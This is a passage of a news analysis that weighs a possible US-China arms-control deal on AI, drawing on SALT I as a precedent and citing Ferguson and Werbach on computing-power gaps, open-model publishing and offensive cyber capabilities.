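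SALT I partly supports Ferguson's argument. In 1972 the United States accepted a freeze that left it with fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union, because only the Soviet Union was building more. A country can sensibly accept second place if it expects to fall further behind without a deal. Chinese leaders who believe the forecast of an 11-to-1 gap in computing power have the same reason to negotiate. If they believe they can match any American model within 18 months, they would do better to wait. The United States also had more bombers and warheads in 1972 to make up for its shortage of launchers, and China would want some similar compensation.

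The country in the lead may be just as unwilling to stop. When Trump postponed his order on AI reviews in May, he said America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. According to ChinaFile, hawks warned in the 1970s that Nixon was handing Moscow nuclear superiority. An agreement that gave up a lead the United States still held would be even easier to attack. But Ferguson argues that the United States cannot afford an unlimited race, since it already spends more on interest than on defence. He also doubts that Trump has the skill to negotiate an alternative.

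A narrower agreement might suit both countries, because neither wants criminals or terrorists to have such models. But China would probably have to stop its companies from publishing their best models where anyone can download them, and the United States would have to restrain firms that Trump has refused to regulate. Werbach thinks neither government will give up AI that can find unknown flaws in an enemy's computers. But Ferguson believes this is the ability that frightens Beijing.
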